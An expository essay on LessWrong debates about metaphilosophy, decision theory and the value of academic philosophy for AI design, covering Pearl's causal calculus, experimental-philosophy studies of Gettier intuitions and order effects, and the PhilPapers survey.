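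A reader called this unfair, because the person knows the rule and the agent doesn't. Dai replied that people usually defend the universal prior by saying it does about as well as any computable rival, even one that starts with special knowledge. He had shown that this defense can fail in an uncomputable world. Yudkowsky conceded that an agent reasoning in logical symbols might sometimes make better decisions in such a world, though not better predictions of what it would see. But he had asked for natural examples, and few people will ever bet on busy beaver numbers.

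Dai asked in 2012 whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice. It probably is for prediction, but an AI may also have goals about things it will never observe, such as the welfare of people in distant parts of the universe. If the AI assigns zero probability to uncomputable physics, it will ignore anyone whose existence depends on such physics, even if it predicts its own observations well.

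### Paying up after losing a coin toss

Dai's other example of a flaw that a maximizer can't see is Bayesian updating. People on the forums discussed a case called counterfactual mugging. A being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the being asks you for the $100.

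Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950 on average. But an ordinary maximizer that sees tails updates its probability of heads to zero and keeps its money. Dai and several others thought it should pay. One reader asked whether this was uncontroversial enough for Dai to assume, and another thought a maximizer would learn to handle such cases with practice.

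The second objection is partly right. A maximizer that expected to meet the being tomorrow would want to make itself an agent that pays, because this raises its expected winnings. But it would have no reason to do so for a coin it had already seen land tails. It could change its behaviour for future tosses without ever concluding that updating had been a mistake.

### Three explanations of human ability

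Dai offered three possible reasons why people can do philosophy when a maximizer can't, and admitted that he didn't know how to tell which was right:

1. Nearly all possible minds can do philosophy, and utility maximizers are a strange exception.
2. Evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else.
3. The ability is rare, and people have it by luck.

If nearly all minds have the ability to do philosophy, minds with very different origins should tend to question their own starting assumptions. The best evidence would come from intelligent aliens, or from AIs with many different designs. An AI trained on human writing would be weaker evidence, because it could have picked up the habit from us. One commenter thought the question wasn't worth much time, since the answer depends on which possible minds you count.

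If the ability to do philosophy is a side effect, it should come with some more useful skill. One reader suggested that evolution selected people for telling stories and winning political arguments, and that such minds should be able to do philosophy, "albeit not terribly well". Another pointed out that babies have to learn that objects still exist when they are out of sight. People therefore need mental tools for building a basic picture of the world, and might use the same tools to improve it. A clever animal that lived alone could help to test these suggestions, because it might be able to do philosophy if the ability comes from learning what the world contains, but shouldn't be able to if it comes from arguing.

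If humans gained the ability to do philosophy by luck, it should be rare among intelligent species and shouldn't be correlated with any skill that evolution favours. Humans having the ability doesn't count against luck because, as one reader noted, only a mind capable of abstract reflection would ask the question. Anyone who asks will therefore have the ability, however rare it is.

Another commenter parodied the puzzle by rewriting the post to be about astronomy. The parody asked why people can see distant stars when evolution couldn't have known that we would need to study galaxies, and the commenter's webcam can't see them. Someone replied that eyes good enough to spot predators in the dark will also see stars. Someone else tried looking with only his left eye and no glasses, and could barely see the stars, but was fairly sure that he could see a predator.

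The joke makes it seem natural to explain philosophical ability as a side effect, since people do many things that evolution never selected for. Scientists can calculate which eyes would detect a star because they know how eyes work. To predict which minds could do philosophy, they would need to know how philosophical ability works, and finding that out is most of what Dai meant by solving metaphilosophy.

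People may also have less of this ability than they think. One reader pointed out that if humans had a philosophical blind spot that hid itself, as the maximizer's does, they would never notice. Someone replied that a single general ability might be enough to overcome every such blind spot. Another commenter suggested instead that people use so many unrelated rules of thumb that the rules never all fail on the same subject. Somebody then asked what decides between the rules when they disagree, and whether that should be called philosophical ability. The only suggestions were that the stronger rules win or that they all settle into a balance, and the person who made them said there was no evidence for either.

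### A mistake for every mind, or only for ours

Dai's second puzzle was what makes the prior wrong. If ruling out the halting box is a mistake, the reason doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to humans. Morality seems different, because Yudkowsky had identified it with an enormous computation particular to human minds. But rationality and morality both concern what an agent ought to do, and arguments about either wouldn't sway a maximizer. Dai wanted to know why rationality should be objective if morality is not.

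Some readers doubted that rationality was objective. One asked in what sense an agent is wrong when it loses money on busy beaver numbers, since making money might not be its goal. Another answered that having different goals doesn't excuse false beliefs, so an agent that loses because it expects the wrong symbol has made a mistake whatever it wants. That seems right for bets the agent actually loses, but it is harder to apply to the halting box, where the agent may never see anything it failed to predict. A reader asked whether Dai had any reason besides intuition to trust the person's judgment over the prior, and another suggested that the person might be the bad philosopher.

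Dai was unsure about this. In the comments, he wrote that he leaned towards seeing the choice of a prior as more like the choice of a utility function than the choice of a decision theory. On that view, an agent that assigns the halting box zero probability has unusual priorities but hasn't missed a truth, so his main example of a mind that can't do philosophy is much weaker. But he also sometimes suspected that there is an objective morality and that people are "just too stupid or philosophically incompetent" to have found it.

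Eight years after the post, a commenter returned to it with an answer to both puzzles. Philosophical skill might be nearly universal, while philosophical ideas are as particular to humans as their ethics. People like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. Some are narrow, such as that chocolate is usually nice. Others are very general, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. People call the most general ones philosophy. These exist because the mind uses the same machinery for wanting many different things, so a description of that machinery covers many cases.

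On the commenter's view, a creature with the same urge to simplify but a different way of making decisions would also do philosophy, but reach different ideas. The commenter offered no evidence for this claim, and it fits ethics and decision theory better than it fits the halting box, which either gives the right answers or doesn't. If the claim is true, an AI could be an excellent philosopher and still have no use for the rule about A, B and C.

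## 2011–2013: the charge that philosophy is a diseased discipline

Dai thought that human philosophy worked well enough to need an explanation, but Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were more struck by how badly academic philosophy worked, at least for people designing AI. They thought that philosophers relied on intuitions without asking what produced them, and that people would do better to start from cognitive science and programming.

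### What "possible" leaves unexplained

Modal logic adds symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. Philosophers usually explain the symbols with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, and possible if it is true in at least one.

In "Against Modal Logics", an essay from August 2008, Yudkowsky complained that explaining "could" in terms of possible worlds leaves out the hard part, because "possible" is just as puzzling as "could". He called this bouncing off the problem. He had to build an AI from parts that exist in the actual world, and "I can't order a possible transistor". Two months earlier, he had explained "could" through a planner that marks states as reachable, which a programmer can at least build.

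He wanted philosophers to explain other mysterious words in the same way, and thought that very few did. His exceptions included Dennett, Derek Parfit and Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who had turned to philosophy. He also thought that philosophers collect positions and arguments without settling anything. That is little help to someone who has to choose an answer and build it into a machine, where a wrong answer could be fatal.

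Several readers defended modal logic. Programmers use it to check software, for example to prove that an account balance is never negative after a certain program runs, meaning that it isn't negative in any state in which the program can finish. A reader who worked on program analysis said he could mechanically translate all such statements into ordinary logic, but rarely did because the modal version was clearer. In these cases, the program's code determines which states are possible. Yudkowsky's complaint is much stronger when nobody has said which worlds count as possible. For instance, philosophers still disagree about whether a world of zombies, beings physically identical to us that have no experiences, is possible.

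John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had taken a milder view in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!* (1997). He thought an AI has to reason about what it and others know, believe, want and owe. Modal logics seemed to him too limited for much of this, though he admitted he had no proof.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky had misjudged the philosophers. In this reader's view, many of them would like to explain possibility but can't convince each other that any particular explanation is right, and perhaps nobody will win that argument without building a working AI. This seems fairer to philosophers but is no more encouraging for an AI designer, because it suggests that people can know to look for a mechanism and still have no agreed way to tell when they have found the right one.

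Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could do better, he should show it, ideally by starting a tradition that others could continue. Muehlhauser thought such a tradition already existed.

### Had LessWrong reinvented Quine?

In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, published on 20 March 2011, Muehlhauser argued that the forum's standard positions were half a century old. W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, had treated philosophy as continuous with science and preferred to dissolve or reframe the traditional big questions. Philosophers had long tried to justify the step from sensory evidence to our picture of the world. Quine proposed to study how people actually take that step, and asked, "Why not settle for psychology?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, discussions of this approach still tend to start from his 1969 paper "Epistemology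 Naturalized".

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had never heard of a central collection of philosophy that explained the mind the way he wanted. Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers did this kind of work, and gave Thagard as an example.

Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered that Quine's followers shared his assumptions. He said that agreeing that evolution is true is different from doing evolutionary biology. He asked for one philosopher who had traced a philosophical question to a specific cognitive algorithm, preferably in a way new to LessWrong.

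Muehlhauser responded with a list of about 20 useful contributions from philosophy, and much of the argument that followed was about who counted as a philosopher. Philosophers regard Alfred Tarski's theory of truth as one of their great successes, but Yudkowsky considered him a mathematician. He credited Judea Pearl's work on causation to AI research, and said that Nick Bostrom's work was a good reason to read famous transhumanists. A reader accused Yudkowsky of drawing a line around whatever he disliked and calling it philosophy, and suggested that the two fields hold a sports-style draft, with the philosophers picking Pearl first.

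Muehlhauser's best example was reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman and Rawls had developed it, and it was central to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's own plan for a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also mentioned a 2004 book by the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout on using research on biases to reason better. He thought it read like a series of LessWrong posts. Yudkowsky replied that he had learned some of the same material from psychologists, who had done the research.

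Another reader suggested the work of the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, which was closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for. Leslie used evidence from cognitive science to explain the meaning of general statements such as "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have colourful tails", which most people accept even though most tigers never eat people and female peacocks don't have colourful tails. The reader thought this counted as dissolving a question. Her work does at least start with puzzling judgements and look for the mental process behind them, but explaining such statements is still far from explaining free will.

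Ignoring philosophers could also lead to mistakes. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky had written that someone looking at a green cup is really seeing a picture in their visual cortex. A reader objected that the person sees the cup itself, which is on the table and may be made of china. If they were seeing a picture in their head, something in there would have to be looking at it, and you would then have to explain how that thing sees. Dennett, whom Yudkowsky admired, had already criticised this idea under the name "Cartesian Theatre", so Yudkowsky could have avoided the mistake by reading more of his work. The mistake does little to weaken the explanation of the falling tree.

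The dispute ended amicably. Yudkowsky explained that he invented positions when he needed them and looked up the closest positions in philosophy afterwards. He said the philosophers' versions never quite suited a Friendly AI, and that some ideas were "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Muehlhauser took his word for this, agreed that reinventing an idea is sometimes easier, and saw no point in arguing about whether LessWrong was a branch of philosophy.

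A commenter called djc thought Muehlhauser had named the wrong predecessor for the forum's philosophy, which djc described as "logical empiricism with a computational twist". Logical empiricism was the movement of Rudolf Carnap and others who wanted to rebuild philosophy with logic and observation. Muehlhauser replied that the movement was basically dead. djc also defended Yudkowsky's way of working, arguing that people who develop their assumptions in isolation usually make mistakes and reinvent things but also have new ideas, and that engaging with everyone else too early can prevent all of this.

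### Why naturalists do poorly too

Eight days later, Muehlhauser published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*. He had just defended philosophy, but he wrote that he probably agreed with Yudkowsky about its value more than most LessWrong readers did. He thought many philosophers in the continental tradition didn't try to be clear. Analytic philosophers, who dominate English-speaking universities, were clearer and better at mathematics, but they relied mainly on intuition, and he thought they used it with almost no idea of how brains work.

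Plato's *Republic* has an early example. Cephalus suggests that justice means telling the truth and returning what you owe. Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. It seems obvious that you shouldn't, so the definition fails. Socrates gives no argument for this verdict and expects everyone to share it.

Philosophers have used the same method on knowledge. Suppose you look at a clock that shows ten past three, which is the correct time, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say you don't know the time. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers spent decades looking for a definition of knowledge that would exclude them.

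Muehlhauser thought this was largely a waste of time. Psychologists had found that people don't store most concepts as lists of conditions that every example must meet, so there may be no such definition to find. He repeated this argument in *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), his answer to the host of a philosophy podcast. A commenter there pointed out that scientists benefit from using tidier concepts than everybody else. They don't count whales as fish, as people once did, and philosophers might improve the concept of knowledge in the same way. This is a good defense of philosophers who want a better concept, but it doesn't help those who want to describe the one people already have.

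Muehlhauser was more interesting on naturalists, the philosophers who follow Quine and already accept that intuitions come from the brain. He thought that even they produced much less useful work than people in AI, statistics or cognitive science, and suggested several reasons:

- Many philosophers have learned, often from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that philosophy is supposed to be useless. Bishop's colleagues complained that his 2004 book was too useful.
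- Naturalists spend much of their time defending basic points, such as that people consist of atoms, against other philosophers.
- They keep reinterpreting dead philosophers, and adjust traditional ideas when it might be better to start again.
- Many have no training in cognitive science or AI.
- Journals prefer familiar debates. A paper on Gettier cases has a better chance than one on how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself.
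- Even their useful work often just summarises what scientists and others have already done.

Muehlhauser called these reasons hypotheses and said they came from thousands of hours of reading. They are plausible, but he didn't count papers or compare fields, so it is hard to know how much each reason matters or even how large the problem is. In 2013 he guessed that 99 per cent of philosophy was "crap", compared with 88 per cent of physics. One reader pointed him to the latest issue of a leading journal in the philosophy of science, which had articles on quantum theory and statistical reasoning. Muehlhauser agreed that this part of the field was useful. He also denied having said that philosophy is useless without brain science, and noted that David Hume and Gottlob Frege had made progress without it.

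Another reader asked whether philosophers who relied on psychology might end up worse off if most of it was also worthless. The worry was reasonable, because psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known results. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist Muehlhauser most wanted philosophers to read, later admitted that he had trusted small studies too much in part of his 2011 book.

### Advice on thinking and advice on writing

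Muehlhauser ended with 11 recommendations for what he called cutting-edge philosophy, most of them about how to write papers. He told people to keep their articles short, explain their goals at the start, use standard terms, cite other work, summarise at the end and choose a good font. This advice is sensible, but a paper could follow all of it and still reach the wrong conclusions.

The recommendation he marked as central was to "think like a cognitive scientist and AI programmer". This means watching for biases, treating your intuitions as the output of algorithms, changing your mind in response to evidence, and avoiding categories that seem simple only because your brain does the sorting for you. He also told people to dissolve disputes about words and move on, reducing to a phrase a method that Yudkowsky's 2008 posts had set out in five steps.

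He had a good argument for learning to program, which was that it keeps you honest because you can't write a confused concept in a programming language. But Thagard's program accepts a number labelled "wrongness of pushing the man" and runs whether or not anyone knows what the number measures. Programming forces you to be explicit, which makes some confusions easier to see, but you still have to notice them yourself.

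Muehlhauser also conceded that "philosophy itself is unavoidable", because many important problems are fundamentally philosophical. A commenter suggested that the only thing philosophical questions have in common is that nobody can imagine solving them except by intuition. If that is right, philosophers rely on intuition because they work on the questions for which nobody has a better method. You could still blame them for using it carelessly, but telling them to use a scientific method instead wouldn't help until somebody had invented one.

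The commenter djc also commented here, and said he was a professional philosopher. Other users noticed that the initials matched those of David John Chalmers, though the person who first guessed it was him called the evidence far from conclusive. In his comments, djc said he thought it was healthy for people on the forum to mostly ignore professional philosophy, and he wanted to know which of their ideas his profession could use. He already knew of their work on Friendly AI and decision theory, especially Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices.

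He had sent Yudkowsky's paper on this theory, over a hundred pages long, to five of the world's leading decision theorists. Those who replied clearly hadn't understood the main idea. Given their expertise, he concluded that the paper wasn't clear enough. Muehlhauser agreed, and said this was why he was campaigning for people to write up the forum's ideas in a standard form. So his advice on writing met a real need. But Yudkowsky was the forum's model of someone who thinks like an AI programmer, and thinking that way hadn't made his theory clear enough to experts, let alone to a machine.

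### Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant

In December 2012, Muehlhauser proposed a curriculum. In *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*, he complained that introductory courses at the best American departments spent too long on people who knew nothing of modern logic, probability or science. He thought this attracted inexact thinkers and taught students to respect methods that had failed. He wanted these replacements:

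| More | Less |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rationality, biases and how to correct them | Informal "critical thinking skills" |
| Mathematical logic and theory of computation | Term logic (the older logic of Aristotle) |
| Probability theory and Bayesian scientific method | Pre-1980 philosophy of science |
| Psychology of concepts and machine learning | Conceptual analysis |
| Formal and computational epistemology | Pre-1980 epistemology |
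| Physics and cosmology | Pre-1980 metaphysics |
| Psychology of choice | Philosophy of free will |
| Moral psychology, decision theory and game theory | Moral philosophy that relies on intuition |
| Cognitive psychology and neuroscience | Pre-1980 philosophy of mind |
| Linguistics and psycholinguistics | Pre-1980 philosophy of language |
| Neuroaesthetics | Aesthetics |
| Causal models and psychology of causal perception | Pre-1980 theories of causation |

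The reading list had eight books, including textbooks on AI, mathematical logic, computation and modern physics. Students would turn to the big questions only after all this, and Muehlhauser bet that they would get further than students trained on Plato and Kant. He said that Carnegie Mellon University already trained its philosophy students somewhat like this, but he didn't compare its graduates with anyone else's. One reader estimated that the whole course would take longer than a medical degree.

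A reader with a background in cognitive science had a more serious objection to the row on morality. Moral psychologists study how people make moral judgements, but people can judge in a certain way and still be wrong. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose psychologists discover that people object to pushing the man off the bridge mainly because it means touching him. You would understand the objection better but still have to decide whether touching him matters.

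Someone answered that Muehlhauser only wanted students to know where their moral intuitions come from, and had paired moral psychology with decision theory and game theory. The reader thought this assumed an answer to one of the main questions in ethics, whether only the results of an action matter. Decision theory also takes an agent's utility function as given, so it can't be used to work out what to value.

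The argument started again under Muehlhauser's reply to Linsenmayer. One commenter thought the gap was easy to close by adding a goal. For example, if you want to catch the 8.15 train and the station is 20 minutes away, you ought to leave by 7.55. Another commenter replied that this tells you how to get what you want, but people sometimes ought not to do what they want, for instance when they want to hurt someone. The first commenter answered that a perfectly informed and rational version of that person wouldn't want to. The second asked how scientists who aren't perfectly rational could find out what such a person would want, and why being rational should limit anyone's desires.

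In a further comment that bears directly on AI, one participant in this exchange wrote that scientists can tell people how to become more rational only if someone has already specified what "more rational" means. The commenter thought that most people trying to write such specifications see their work as "more like doing philosophy" than like following the methods of science.

### How causation became mathematics

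Causation was Muehlhauser's favourite evidence that philosophical questions can become technical. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), he wrote that philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and gradually made ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s, Pearl and others showed mathematically that you can sometimes infer causes without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser hoped that each part of the Friendly AI problem would go the same way.

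A medical example shows what the mathematics does. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden condition. Doctors give a treatment to 80 per cent of the patients who have it and 20 per cent of those who don't. The treatment does nothing. Patients with the condition recover 20 per cent of the time and the others recover 80 per cent of the time, with or without it. For 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

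| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Without the condition | 100 | 80 | 400 | 320 |
| All patients | 500 | 160 (32%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

The recovery rate would be 50 per cent whether you gave the treatment to all 1,000 patients or to nobody. If you gave it to everyone, 100 of the 500 patients with the condition and 400 of the 500 without the condition would recover. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would nevertheless think the treatment was terrible.

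Ordinary probability has a symbol for the chance of recovery among people who happened to receive the treatment, but none for the chance of recovery if you make everyone take it. Pearl added one, written "do". The two calculations differ only in how they weight the patients with and without the condition:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50

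In the first line, the condition has a weight of 0.8 because 80 per cent of the treated patients have it. In the second, it has a weight of 0.5, its share of all patients, because doctors no longer choose whom to treat.

To know which weights to use, you draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from the condition to both the treatment and recovery. To represent imposing the treatment, you delete the arrow into it and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl's calculus has rules for working out from the graph when you can calculate an action's effect from observational data, and what you would need to measure. In this case you need to know who has the condition, because otherwise you can't tell from the figures whether the treatment is useless or harmful.

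Sometimes the data can also help you draw the graph. Suppose flat batteries and empty fuel tanks are unrelated, and either one stops a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, the ones with full tanks are more likely to have flat batteries. When two things are unrelated in general but related among cases that share a third, this suggests that the third is an effect of both. The inference doesn't need an experiment, but it assumes that causes don't happen to cancel each other out.

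Yudkowsky doubted that Pearl had built on philosophy, because he remembered most philosophers dismissing causation as an illusion. A reader corrected him. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had analysed statements about what would have happened otherwise, and Lewis used them to explain causation. On his account, roughly, a spark caused a fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. To decide what would have happened, Lewis compared possible worlds, a notion Yudkowsky had complained about in 2008. Pearl replaced the comparison with a definite operation on a graph. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had also worked on causes as things that change probabilities, and Clark Glymour, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, helped develop the causal networks that AI researchers now use. The biologist Sewall Wright made an important contribution from outside philosophy by solving a simpler version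 of the problem decades earlier.

Pearl's success doesn't quite meet the standard that Yudkowsky set for others in "Against Modal Logics". As another reader noticed, Pearl took mechanisms and interventions as basic and didn't explain them in non-causal terms. His calculus is still extremely useful, which suggests that you can make progress on a question by getting the relations between its concepts right, even if you don't explain every concept.

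Claims about causation could also be tested by experiment, unlike many claims in philosophy. Doctors can assign the treatment at random, so that it no longer depends on the hidden condition, and see whether about half of each group recovers. If the calculus had predicted 32 per cent, the trial would have shown that it was wrong. No trial could show whether two identical runs of a happy program are worth twice as much as one.

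Muehlhauser knew that one success didn't make the rest easy. He wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, which some very capable thinkers had called a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience before it turned out to have subtle gaps. The mathematics was correct, but somebody had to notice that it didn't cover the whole original problem. Dai had done this with the halting box by imagining a case and trusting his sense that the agent was wrong about it, the same method Socrates used to refute Cephalus.

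Muehlhauser wanted his remedy to produce more people who could make such judgements well. He told a commenter that he didn't expect to reform universities in time to make a difference, so he was writing for amateurs and for students of mathematics and computer science who might work on Friendly AI. When someone asked about his strategy, he mentioned hundreds of hours of conversation with promising people. He also interviewed researchers about how they worked. *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists some of Muehlhauser's questions, such as what a mathematically gifted student should read and which "thinking tactics" Aaronson used himself. Answers to such questions can help a student improve judgement they already have, but a programmer would have to write that judgement down.

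## Testing the diagnosis: intuitions, expertise and agreement

Muehlhauser's complaint that philosophers trust their intuitions too much came mostly from his own reading, but other people had been collecting data on intuitions since at least 2001. In experimental philosophy, which borrows its methods from psychology, researchers present philosophers' cases to many people and study what affects their answers. If people's answers depend on their ethnic background or on which case they read first, it is hard to see why those answers should count as evidence about knowledge or morality.

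### Bob, Jill and the Pontiac

In a Gettier case, somebody has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. For example, somebody might form a true belief about the time by looking at a stopped clock that happens to be right.

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave students at Rutgers University in New Jersey another case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that her car is American or only believes it.

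Of 66 Western students, 49 gave the answer philosophers expect, that Bob only believes it. Only 10 of 23 East Asian students and 9 of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent agreed. The researchers had expected something like the East Asian result, because psychologists had reported that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things, and a Gettier case closely resembles ordinary knowledge. They had no such reason to expect a difference among the South Asian students, and at first set those answers aside. They concluded that when philosophers appeal to "our" intuitions, it is fair to ask whose intuitions they mean.

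The groups were very small. If two of the 13 East Asian students who credited Bob with knowledge had changed their minds, the majority answer would have been the opposite.

Kim and Yuan's *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* repeated the survey at Yale with exactly the same wording. This time 85.4 per cent of 82 East Asian students said that Bob only believes it, as did 86.2 per cent of 58 white students. Whether English was their first language made almost no difference among the East Asian students. Jennifer Nagel's team in Canada and Hamid Seyedsayamdost, working mainly in Britain, had already looked for the gap and not found it, but their surveys differed more from the original. Nagel's participants, for instance, read 16 other cases before the one about Bob and Jill.

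All these students answered in English, so for *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, using English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one of their stories, Paul's wife Mary is late home. He calls a hospital, hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Paul is right that his wife is in hospital, and the question is whether he knows it.

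Most of the Americans, Brazilians and Japanese said no, but nearly two-thirds of the Bengali speakers said yes. A second question asked everyone to choose between saying that Paul knows and that he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know. On this question the four countries didn't differ significantly, and in each a clear majority denied that Paul knows. The researchers suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing can also cover believing. The wording of the second question may have made people more likely to choose the more careful answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they chose it much less often for a story about ordinary knowledge.

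A bigger worry is that the final figures come from only 245 people. The researchers left out participants who thought a character's belief was unjustified. This makes sense, since a Gettier case needs a justified belief, but it removed more than half the sample. The study is good evidence that people who consider the belief justified tend to reach the philosophers' verdict, but it suggests that many people don't consider it justified.

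Later work mostly points towards agreement across cultures. Yuan and Kim (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, found that three surprising American results about when people credit someone with knowledge also held in mainland China, Taiwan and South Korea. But Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared Gettier cases where the evidence is genuine with cases where it only appears to be, and some of their results differed between India and the US.

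### How much people differ

One failed result doesn't discredit experimental philosophy. Florian Cova led a project in which 20 teams in eight countries repeated 40 of the field's experiments. Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis* reports that about 70 per cent of the results replicated, compared with around 35 per cent in a similar project for psychology. The sample started with studies from 2003, so it didn't include Bob and Jill.

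Claims about differences between groups seem to have replicated much less often. Kim and Yuan calculated from an earlier list of replications that 85 per cent of the studies claiming such a difference had failed to replicate, compared with about 14 per cent of the others.

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, came to think that its early message had been wrong. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cited 30 studies in which a pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery objected in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* that he had been selective. They counted 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that reported differences. Knobe replied, in a passage Downes quotes on his blog, that many of these studies concerned personality or thinking style, not culture, age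 or gender. He added in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that even where groups differ, the core finding usually appears in all of them.

Another case from the 2001 survey shows that the two sides are partly talking about different things. In it, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, though he doesn't know this has happened. He guesses that it is 71 degrees, and it is. About 32 per cent of the Western students thought he really knows the temperature, compared with 12 per cent of the East Asians. The difference is sizeable, but most people in both groups said that he only believes it.

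This is reassuring if you want to know whether most people share your intuition about Charles, but less so if you want to use the strength of people's intuitions as weights in a program like Thagard's, where a small change in a number can reverse the result.

### The order of the cases

Even if ordinary people's judgements were unreliable, philosophers could reply that they are experts, and that nobody tests a theory in physics by asking the public. This reply assumes that philosophical training improves people's judgements, which researchers can check.

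Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral cases in varying orders. Some cases were about whether it is worse to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and others about whether it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The rest were about moral luck, meaning whether people deserve more blame when the same behaviour happens to turn out badly. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

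The order in which the philosophers read the cases also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, which requires correcting a few bad judgements by bringing them into line with principles, because a philosopher who had read the same cases in a different order might have started with different principles.

Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tested the trolley problem again, along with a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless you act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Saying that 400 people will die under the first programme describes the same outcome. In Tversky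 and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when they read about deaths.

Philosophers were no less prone to such effects than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case didn't help. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* adds that the order of cases affected even philosophers who knew the cases or considered themselves experts, and that later studies have confirmed the findings.

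Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stich looked at a different influence, whether a moral case is about "you" or somebody else. They found that philosophers sometimes answer differently from other people, but found no sign that the philosophers' answers are more reliable.

These results support Muehlhauser's diagnosis but cast doubt on his remedy, which was for philosophers to read Kahneman and watch for biases. If philosophers who already know the trolley problem are still swayed by the order of the cases, reading about biases may not be enough. However, a short delay in an online survey is a weak test of careful reflection, and years of practice with feedback might help more. People are also easier to sway on cases where they are already torn, and nobody has found that changing the order of cases makes philosophers approve of clearly wrong acts, such as murder for fun.

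### Cappelen's objection

Herman Cappelen thinks this whole line of research starts from a mistake. In his *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, he denies that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. Boghossian explains in *Philosophy Without Intuitions?* that this claim is about what philosophers actually do, not what they should do. If Cappelen is right, experimental philosophers and Muehlhauser have criticized philosophers for a practice that isn't characteristic of them.

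The stopped clock case shows why someone might agree with him. A philosopher who denies that you know the time can argue that you were right only by luck and that knowledge requires more than luck, instead of just saying that it seems that way. You can assess that argument without asking about anyone's intuitions.

Cappelen's *X-Phi without Intuitions?* discusses a common reply, that experimental philosophy doesn't need the word "intuition". Philosophers make judgements about cases, whatever you call them, and it is a problem if those judgements depend on the order of the cases. This reply seems right to the extent that philosophers use the judgements to support their theories. Giving reasons doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the order also changed which principles philosophers accepted, and they would offer those principles as reasons. In the clock example, somebody still has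 to decide whether knowledge is incompatible with luck.

### What 1,785 philosophers think

Unreliable starting points would matter less if philosophers corrected each other and gradually came to agree. David Bourget and Chalmers have twice asked philosophers what they believe. Their first survey, in 2009, reached 931 philosophers at 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers 2014). *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* had 1,785 respondents and 100 questions, up from 30.

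Three of the questions concern subjects that the forums cared about: free will, moral realism and Newcomb's problem. Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts, and anti-realists deny it. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

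If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so people who take both get $1,000 more than they would have got from the closed box alone, whatever is in it. Yudkowsky wanted his decision theory to take only the closed box.

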